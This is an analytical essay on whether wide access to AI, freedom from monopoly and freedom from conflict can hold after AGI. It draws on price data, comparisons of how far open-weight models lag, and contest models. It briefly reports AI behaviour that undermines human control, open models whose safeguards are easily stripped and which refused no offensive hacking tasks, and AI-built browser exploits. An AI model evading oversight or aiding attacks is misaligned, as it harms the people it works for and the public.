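# Access, monopoly and conflict after AGI: whether the conditions for a good society can be expected to hold

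## The three conditions and why they matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Several large companies are trying to build it, and the people who run them, along with some philosophers and economists, have written hopefully that it could bring cures for disease, far higher incomes, and expert help for anyone who wants it. These accounts usually assume three conditions: most people can use advanced AI, no single company, government or faction controls it unchecked, and states neither fight over it nor use it to make authoritarian rule permanent. If any of these conditions fails, most people could get little of the promised benefit, and perhaps end up worse off than they are now, even if the technology works perfectly.

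### Basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, reserves the term for systems that outperform at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is close to the definition above. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, requires only the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It argues that current models already exceed humans in many respects but are not yet general enough. Its examples of what AI has done include finding nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system and drafting repairs for them, and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under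 two weeks.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. A post-AGI society is one in which AI can do most of the work that people are now paid for.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also uses "frontier AI" for the software agents and robots that run on such models. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are publicly available. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Better algorithms can do more with the same compute, so forecasters also track "effective compute", which counts algorithmic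 improvements as if they were extra chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, then round the result down from about 11. There is a good deal of uncertainty in each factor.

### How to tell whether each condition holds

Access comes in four degrees. The lowest is using a service, which the provider can refuse, reprice or switch off. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used them, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably under 10 per cent.

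The second degree is running a copy. Someone with an open-weight model on their own machine doesn't need anyone's permission to keep using it, though the copy will be somewhat out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability.

The third degree is command of a lot of compute. One copy of a model is not much use against a rival who can run a million. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* that after AGI, whoever can spend the most on running models will have the greatest cognitive abilities. Today three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.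 The fourth degree is a say in the rules or a share in the ownership. A person might have a free, excellent AI service and still have no influence over what it refuses to do or where the profits go.

Falling prices help much more with the lower degrees of access than with the higher ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. But those are prices for today's abilities. In a contest, such as defending a computer network against attackers, an AI's value depends on how it compares with the other side's, so a cheap old model may be worth very little. A claim that everyone will have access should therefore specify the degree of access and how far the AI is from the frontier. At a minimum, the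 condition holds if most people in most countries can use something close to the frontier and no provider can cut them off at will.

Monopoly is control of advanced AI by one company, state or group that others cannot check. A large market share is not enough. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 per cent of the market for AI chips in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors. Both firms are very powerful, but they still have to obey courts and governments. A company, state or group is dominant but does not have a monopoly in this sense if a legislature, a court, a rival or its own staff can still stop it from doing something that nearly everyone else objects to.

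Power concentration is a wider notion than AI monopoly. It means that a very small group makes the decisions that matter without effective checks, whether or not it owns the best AI. Stead and Hobbs define the extreme version by three requirements: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire great power, that actor uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement entrenches itself until nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. An AI monopoly could lead to this, but they also describe a government that joins AI to an existing security apparatus, and a developer that sells its systems to everyone while keeping almost all of the economic gain. In the developer's case, power concentrates even though nearly everybody has access of the lowest degree. Conversely, a monopoly held by an unchecked actor who governs kindly wouldn't meet the second requirement. It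 would still be a monopoly, since everyone else's position would depend on the holder's continued goodwill.

Absence of conflict requires three things: no war between great powers, no hardened division into hostile blocs, and no entrenched authoritarian rule. Division into hostile blocs goes beyond tariffs and rivalry; groups of states shut each other out of technology and treat the other side's progress as a threat. Authoritarian rule is entrenched if it would outlast lost elections, uprisings and the death of the ruler. This third part concerns what states do to their own people as well as to each other. MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), separates three routes to it: a democracy turns autocratic, an existing autocracy uses AI to strengthen its control, or an autocracy comes to dominate the rest of the world.

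### Where hopeful accounts assume the conditions

AI company leaders tend to promise access. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critique of their essays, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI on putting AI "into the hands of as many people as possible", and cites a projection by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI-driven growth could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head within a decade. It objects that the people promised these benefits have no part in deciding what AGI should be or which risks are acceptable. They get the first degree of access without the fourth. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes two futures for poorer countries, both with powerful AI, that differ in who controls it. In one, a person born somewhere remote gets the same diagnosis and schooling as a person in a rich city. In the other, an AGI economy needs neither the labour nor the resources of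 poor regions, and science, capital and political power gather in the few places that own the technology.

An undated forum post, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, sorts the more worked-out proposals into five clusters, which can overlap.

| Vision | The idea | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance and bargaining | Wealth and better tools for making deals cause cooperation to pay more than conflict | Power stays spread out, defence stays cheap, and the tools work |
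| Liberal pluralism | Groups live by their own values, and anyone may leave | Leaving remains possible even when some actors are vastly more capable than others |
| Waypoint futures | Humanity puts off permanent choices and keeps reflecting | The institutions that keep options open don't themselves become permanent |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity settles for a bounded share of the universe in a deal with its AI successors | Humans have some leverage, and something holds the AIs to the deal |
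| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want after reflection | The process doesn't distort what people want |

The first cluster depends most on the three conditions. Its reasoning is that when everyone is about to become very rich, fighting over a bigger share isn't worth it. That holds only if nobody already has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals combined, because such an actor would not need to cooperate. It also needs a favourable offence-defence balance, meaning that protecting what one has requires fewer resources than taking what others have. Finally, people must care more about how much they have than about having more than their neighbours, which is far from obvious when they are competing for status or a disputed holy site.

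So the vision assumes distributed power rather than creating it. The post also finds that positive visions in general lack a theory of transition. They describe the end state but skip the period when AI is advancing quickly, the institutions for cooperation are unfinished, and a last scramble for position might look attractive. Marcus Hutter's *Job-Less Utopia*, a book about an economy without jobs, has much the same gap. A review of the book grants that governments could tax AI's output and pay everyone an income, but finds no explanation of how citizens whose labour nobody needs would keep any political voice, or how people outside the United States would benefit at all.

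In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a halfway stage at which a society is well placed to reach a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. He contrasts it with utopianism, which picks an ideal end state and has a poor record, and with "protopianism", which fixes the most urgent problems one at a time and so gives little guidance when many huge ones arrive together. MacAskill thinks a society can prepare for an unknown goal, much as a teenager with no idea what career to choose can still see that a good education will keep options open.

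More exactly, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where a best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. For example, if a best feasible outcome is worth 100 and a ruined future is worth nothing, a society with a 60 per cent chance of the first and a 40 per cent chance of the second has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies.

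MacAskill's provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to coordinate to avoid war, so it explicitly covers part of the third condition. It is less clear whether such a society needs the second, avoiding monopoly. A single holder of superintelligence could close off any option it disliked, which would make it harder to keep a wide variety of futures possible. But the arithmetic doesn't rule out a dictator who would probably steer well. MacAskill notes that on some moral views, an outcome reached through a seizure of power could never count as near-best, however pleasant. How much viatopia depends on avoiding monopoly is therefore partly a moral question and partly a question of how unchecked rulers would behave.

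### How experts rank the danger

People who study AI risk see concentrated power as a much greater danger than the hopeful accounts suggest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk with 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see everyone else's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. This one ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

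Power centralisation came fourth by severity, at 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks tied at 3.49: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (racing), and weapons and cyberattacks. Gaps that small mean little, so the four are better treated as sharing the top. Under business as usual, the panel gave power centralisation an 18 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12 to 25. With precautions, that estimate fell to 11 per cent, while the one for competitive dynamics fell further, from about 17 to 7. One participant's explanation was that the organisations building AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, so the process reinforces itself. When all the experts picked their three greatest worries from the full list, 23.5 per cent chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

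The category behind the 18 per cent covered unfair distribution of benefits as well as monopoly, so the figure is not the probability of an AI monopoly. Someone worried mainly about inequality could have scored it highly, and "catastrophic" could mean a financial loss of over $100 billion as well as authoritarian lock-in. The participants were specialists, some of whom had put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. The estimates also run only to 2030, which may be before any post-AGI society exists. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

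### Why assume that AI does what its controllers intend

An AI is intent-aligned if it reliably does what its controller intends, whether good or bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the common view that the outcome depends entirely on alignment, with humanity permanently losing control if it fails and AI solving the remaining problems if it succeeds. Whoever controls an aligned superintelligence could use it to take over. Some dangers will arrive before aligned superintelligence. Some remedies also have to come early, such as agreements to share power, which are presumably easier to sign while nobody yet knows who will be ahead.

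Assuming intent alignment from the start excludes AI that pursues its own goals and isolates this second set of problems. These are harms that somebody chose, or that several parties produced together though none of them wanted it, as can happen with wars. Under this assumption, much also depends on who counts as the "controller", since a model may answer to a user, to the company that trained it and to a government above both. MacAskill points out in *How to Make the Future Better* that any project building superintelligence has to settle this chain of command, and that the obvious default puts the project's own governing board at the top.

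The assumption doesn't describe current systems. Casper and colleagues call AI behaviour that undermines human control a major practical challenge for safety testing. The two kinds of problem also make each other worse, since developers in a race have a reason to release systems they haven't made safe. The assumption leaves out the AI's character too. A purely intent-aligned system would help its controller overthrow a government, whereas one that refused would act as a check on the controller. MacAskill argues in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* for working out what character a superintelligence should have. The assumption also leaves out the separate question of whether AI systems might have interests of their own.

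### How the conditions pull against each other

Securing one condition can damage another. Wide access to an open-weight model can limit a dominant firm's monopoly power, because the firm can demand less of customers who can switch, at least for tasks where being some months behind the frontier doesn't matter. But the same access can make conflict worse. Casper and colleagues report that open-weight models have played a part in many incidents of misuse. Users can remove the safeguards fairly easily, and no one can recall the weights after release, so wide access also helps attackers.

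Reducing the risk of conflict can also raise the risk of monopoly, and vice versa. MacAskill observes that a country far ahead of its rivals could slow AI development at the most dangerous moment without losing its lead, and that a single international project would make development less of a race. Either plan risks creating an extremely powerful entity that nobody can restrain, so he favours versions that divide power within the leading country or coalition. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* traces much of the disagreement between visions to this trade-off. People who most fear extreme misuse will accept more concentrated power, while those who most fear a permanent, unchangeable order would rather spread power out and accept some chaos.

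## How access to advanced AI spreads and how it is withheld

Suppose a company trains a model that can diagnose a rare disease from a photograph. At first only the company's staff can use it, and it may never reach a nurse in a rural clinic. The company may keep the model internal or open it only to vetted users. It may sell the model to anyone, but at a price the clinic can't afford. Sanctions may forbid the company to serve the nurse's country, or the company's own government may press it not to release the model at all. Even if the service is sold locally, the nurse needs a device, electricity, a connection, a language the model handles well, and enough skill to notice when an answer is wrong.

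Some of these obstacles shrink within months as prices fall and rivals catch up, but others, such as the lack of a power line, can last for decades.

### Falling prices

AI of a given ability gets cheaper very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. The price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold drop.

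The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66 per cent a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors arrive. At the initial rate, a buyer who can afford only a tenth of the launch price waits a little over six months. A high price therefore mostly delays access for someone who wants one fixed task done.

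In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built price indices from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of any one model fell only about 10 per cent a year, while prices adjusted for the improving quality of the models on sale fell by about half each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling. Newer models "reason" at length before they answer, so they use more tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge, and token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's quality adjustment is sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data shifts the index by two-thirds of the measured decline.

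The two results are compatible because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches an old standard, while Zhu's index covers a market in which customers keep moving to newer models that produce longer answers. A user can get last year's ability for almost nothing but has to keep paying to stay near the frontier. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's post, objected that part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy, because investors are covering AI companies' losses.

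Using AI models near the frontier is still expensive by the standards of a poor country. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that a leading Chinese model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. A software agent that wrote a million tokens a day would cost $10 a day for its output alone, more than many people in the poorest countries earn in a day.

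### Copying and open weights

Prices fall partly because rivals copy each other. Published papers and staff who change jobs spread methods, and a successful product shows competitors which approach is worth trying. A rival can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than finding good answers by trial and error.

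How much Chinese developers have relied on distillation is disputed. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese column about the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro, describes a campaign against the practice by Anthropic, OpenAI and three US security agencies. Chinese laboratories then released no flagship model for about two months, which critics took as proof that they had depended on copying. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, had already attributed the previous version's gains to its own architecture. The column treats K3.1 Pro as further evidence for Moonshot's explanation, because the model improved after American companies had tightened their defences. Neither the gap nor the improvement is strong evidence, since two months is a short time between large models and a developer can keep training on outputs it collected before the defences tightened.

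The column also argues that distillation can help a follower catch up but can't put it in the lead. That seems right as long as the follower has no other source of progress. Distillation also gives the leader a reason to keep its best model private, since nobody can distil a model they can't query.

Open weights spread access further than copying does, because users no longer need the developer's permission. They still need hardware that can run the model, however. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at a compact 4 bits each, they fill 1.5 terabytes, over 90 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Most people will therefore use such a model through a company that hosts it. They still gain some independence, because many companies can host the same weights, so no single one can cut everybody off.

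### How far open models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from different years on one scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most major open-weight models released since 2024 were two to six months behind at release, with no obvious trend.

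Other measurements use different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, has its own index of general ability. Barry applied a cybersecurity version of that index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also covers cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, combines 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret questions.

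| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, earlier in 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, against 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Various | 4–6 months on public questions, 8–10 on secret ones |

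The difference between public and secret questions is a reason to doubt the shortest estimates of open models' lag. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score more than its ability. If open models benefit more from this than closed models do, they will do worse on unfamiliar work than their headline lag suggests.

The longer lag in cybersecurity may be partly deliberate in future. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software, then reduced it before releasing the weights. By contrast, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that testers set it.

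### What a lag in months means

A lag of three months means that people who can't get the best closed model, or don't trust its provider, must wait about three months for an open one that does as well on the same tests. In the meantime, the open model could be slightly worse or much worse, depending on how fast the frontier is moving.

Suppose some measure of ability, such as the length of task a model can finish, doubles at the frontier every *d* months. A frontier model's ability on that measure is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times that of a model *L* months behind. If the lag stays at three months, this factor is about 1.4 when the doubling time is six months, 2 when it is three months, and 8 when it is one month.

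The gap in ability can widen while the lag shrinks. A follower six months behind trails by a factor of 2 if ability doubles every six months, but a follower four months behind trails by a factor of 4 if ability doubles every two months. So the shorter cybersecurity lag that AISI measured doesn't by itself show that open models have come closer in ability.

Raschka's scores suggest that this kind of acceleration is happening. The closed frontier rose from about 323 points on 9 June to about 337 on 1 September and 368 on 3 December. It gained around 14 points in the first 84 days and 31 in the next 93, so its pace roughly doubled. At the earlier pace, Kimi's three-month lag would have left it about 15 points behind instead of 31. The calculation is crude, because the frontier jumps whenever a company launches a model, and a point may not represent the same amount of ability across the scale.

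These lags are also measured from the day a closed model went on sale, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that matches it three months after the sale date comes six months after the company's own staff began using it.

A short lag today doesn't mean the lag will be short next year. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. If the few companies that release strong open weights stopped doing so, the lag would keep growing by a day every day. They might stop because of the cost of training. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as depending more on economics than on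 ability. It also suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a rival can't easily copy.

How much the gap matters depends on the use. A clinic that needs to recognise malaria can use any model that does so reliably, even if far more advanced models exist. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, observes that costs drop enormously once an open model can do a given task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If that pattern holds, poorer users will be able to afford AI for a growing number of tasks, but they will always get the newest capabilities later than others.

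### Why developers and governments hold capabilities back

Developers may keep a model internal because it is too expensive to serve to millions of people or worth more as a tool for their own research. They also consider some abilities too dangerous for general release. In September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. The company planned to release the model broadly but to limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Two customers using Astra could therefore have quite different access to its abilities.

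One argument for vetted release is that people benefit from a new medicine without using the model that designed it. The argument is weaker for security, because every hospital and bank has its own network to protect and would benefit from the best tools. Vetting probably also favours large organisations in rich countries, because developers already know them and can easily check them.

It is also unclear how long such limits last. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and larger. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took their view to be that nobody can now reserve AI's offensive abilities for well-meaning users, and agreed. Later evidence supports part of this. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026)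 reports a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security patches that hadn't yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

But "moot" is too strong, because if open models are six months behind in cybersecurity, vetted defenders have six months to find and repair weaknesses. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare, which implies that the time is useful.

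The most serious known case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secure. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, don't share them.

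Anthropic had been much more open a few months earlier. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened a system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, which is probably why Anthropic was less open about them. Laboratories can therefore withhold scientific knowledge as well as products.

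The US government's role is less certain. News reports in early December said the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked laboratories to pause such research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause and that it's unclear whether every laboratory complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed accounts of such a request. The companies' joint statement neither confirms a request nor announces a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

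VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The article doesn't name the models or its sources, so outsiders can't check the claim. If it is accurate, one government already helps decide which models the rest of the world may use, without publishing its reasons.

Secrecy of this kind can probably do little more than delay discovery by others. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and VandeHei reports that Google, to a lesser extent, had also told officials of unexpectedly fast progress. Other laboratories with similar models could presumably find such weaknesses too. The delay is still useful, because everyone who relies on the weaker cryptography has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems off it in the first half of 2027, several years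 earlier than they had planned.

### Who can use what is on sale

For most people today, these delays at the frontier matter less than whether they can use any AI at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that use is probably still rare across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled, so the number of users is becoming a less accurate measure of access. A person who asks a free chatbot one question a week would count as one user, as would a firm that runs agents all night. National averages also hide differences in use between rich and poor. A country where 10 per cent of people use AI may have near-universal use in its wealthy districts and almost none in its villages.

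The machines that run AI are even less evenly spread. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The other countries, with about four-fifths of the world's people, share the remaining 18 per cent or so. A student in Nairobi could still use a model in Virginia, but that access would depend on foreign companies and governments, and on export controls if Kenya wanted to buy its own chips.

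Phones and data centres both need memory chips, so building many data centres can raise the price of phones. If prices rose by a fifth, for example, a $170 phone would cost $204. People can buy second-hand or keep an old phone for longer, but the phone can still easily cost more than using the AI. The extra $34 would buy 85,000 answers at four hundredths of a cent each, the price of the science questions in Roodman and Bye's example.

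Cheaper models don't remove the other obstacles to access. People still need electricity to charge a phone and an internet connection to use a hosted model. Models tend to do worse in languages with little written text to train on, and people who read poorly may need to speak to the model instead of typing. Skill matters too, because a confident wrong answer about a drug dose is most dangerous to someone who can't check it.

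### Can poor countries skip stages of development?

Mobile phones let many poor countries skip building landlines, and optimists expect AI to offer a similar shortcut to expertise. A country needs decades to train enough doctors, teachers and engineers. If a model can do much of their thinking at almost no cost, the country could benefit from expertise before it has the universities to train its own experts. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* accepts that this is possible in principle, because research and planning, once automated, no longer have to happen where experts live.

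The case is strongest where people mainly lack knowledge, as when a farmer needs to identify a crop disease or a pupil has nobody to explain algebra. It is weaker where they also lack other things. A model may identify the right antibiotic, but the clinic may have none. According to the paper, a system could design an excellent farm policy or supply chain and achieve nothing if local institutions can't carry it out.

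The opposing claim is that AI will make many people in poor countries economically irrelevant. The paper argues that even colonial exploitation depended on people's labour. An economy run by AGI might not need that labour, and people whose work nobody needs lose their wages and their bargaining power. Land and natural resources would keep some value, but their owners might need hardly any local workers to use them.

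The paper's more original argument is that exclusion can begin well before machines can do everyone's job. In its scenario, AI systems decide who gets loans, contracts, insurance and public support. These systems favour people who are "machine-legible", meaning they have a stable identity, traceable payments and work whose quality is easy to measure. A street trader who deals in cash has none of these and gets no loan. Without the loan, the trader creates no repayment record, so the next application looks just as bad. The trader is excluded even though their work may be as useful as ever and no machine has replaced it.

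This mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure its size, and AI could also counteract it. A lender that finds it too expensive to assess a $50 loan by hand might be able to use a model to interview the trader and analyze photographs of the stall. Mobile payments also leave records that a lender could use. Whether lenders use AI this way will depend on what they find profitable and what the law requires.

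Kalash's *The Abundance Paradox* is more concerned with dependence between states. Many countries would rely on foreign AGI for health care, research and even national security, and the suppliers could use that reliance as leverage, much as oil producers did in the twentieth century. Wealthy states might also be able to tax AI profits and pay their citizens an income, while poorer ones became more dependent on outside providers. The comparison with oil is imperfect, since a country that has downloaded an open-weight model keeps it after an embargo begins. The country would still need chips and electricity to run the model, which would fall further behind newer ones each month.

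The hopeful and the gloomy claim can both come true, because the hopeful one is mainly about people using AI and the gloomy one is mainly about people selling their work. A family could have better medical advice than any of its ancestors had but no way to earn money. Cheap AI would lower the cost of many services, but the family's country would still have to pay for imported medicines, machines and phones, which it has usually done by exporting goods, resources or labour.

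*The Invisibility Hypothesis* describes a mixed, middle scenario as the most likely. People with capital and foreign connections stay part of the world economy wherever they live, while informal workers gradually lose their connection to it. The widest gap might then be between people who live a few streets apart in Lagos or Lima, and comparisons between countries would largely miss it.

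## Whether wide access keeps power balanced

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argues that if nearly everyone could use advanced AI, people would be safe from domination because they could check one another. He made this case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he added that centralisation worries him more than any specific risk other people talk about.

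### The argument for balance

Zuckerberg argues that because people have different values, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He concludes that it couldn't be benevolent to everyone, however well its makers had aligned it. He thinks safety has to come from a balance of power, as in a democracy, where people and institutions with competing interests limit one another.

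He supports this with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair the weaknesses. A single business with superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but if every business had it, they could all create new things.

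Wide access to AI helps more with security and invention than with lawsuits. In court, one side's gain is the other's loss, so equal access only makes the contest fair. Better security and more invention can leave everyone better off, which is a reason to spread AI even if people never have equal amounts of it.

The premise about values doesn't quite establish the conclusion, because a single system could enforce a few common rules and otherwise let people live as they like, much as a liberal state does without sharing every citizen's values. The stronger reason to fear such a system is that its controller could drop those rules at any time and nobody could object effectively. Zuckerberg is right about that danger, but in his examples he compares one holder of superintelligence with universal access. He doesn't consider the case where everyone has the same model and a few people can run far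 more of it.

### Same model, different amounts of compute

Economists have a simple formula for contests between unequal sides. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discusses it for battles, lawsuits, election campaigns and even rivalries between siblings. If one side commits resources *x* and the other commits *y*, the first side's chance of winning is

*x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

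The exponent *m*, which Hirshleifer calls the "mass effect parameter", measures how strongly resources decide the outcome. When *m* is close to zero, the contest is nearly a lottery (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013, *Contest functions*). When *m* is extremely large, the side that commits more almost always wins. The table gives the richer side's chance of winning if compute is the only resource that matters.

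| Richer side's compute | *m* = 0.1 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 56% | 76% | 91% |
| 1,000 times as much | 67% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

A good case can partly offset an opponent's advantage in compute. Suppose a tenant's case is strong enough to win 90 per cent of the time against a landlord with equal compute. If the landlord has 1,000 times as much, the tenant still wins 82 per cent of the time when *m* is 0.1, but less than 1 per cent when *m* is 1. Zuckerberg's first thought experiment therefore depends heavily on the value of *m*, which he doesn't discuss.

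Good estimates of *m* are scarce even for contests between people. Jia and colleagues explain that researchers can't observe effort directly and contestants change their effort as they see who is winning. Board games are easier to study. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AI models to play the strategy game Hex and found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The formula gives that result when *m* is 1.

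Jones's fitted curve implies a slightly higher figure. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points on the Elo scale used in chess. A rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a player's strength, according to *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), so *m* is 500/400, or 1.25. Jones also found that a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in the compute used to choose moves during play. That puts *m* at about 1.1 for running a model, which is the more relevant figure for rivals using the same model.

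Hex has a ceiling, however, because extra compute gives no advantage once both sides play perfectly. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicted that diminishing returns would erase most of the advantage of large budgets across AI. Their follow-up with two other researchers, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), showed that this depends on how performance is measured. It compared a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed and who benefits only from better hardware and algorithms. The gap between them eventually closes on any score with a maximum, but on a score without one it closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

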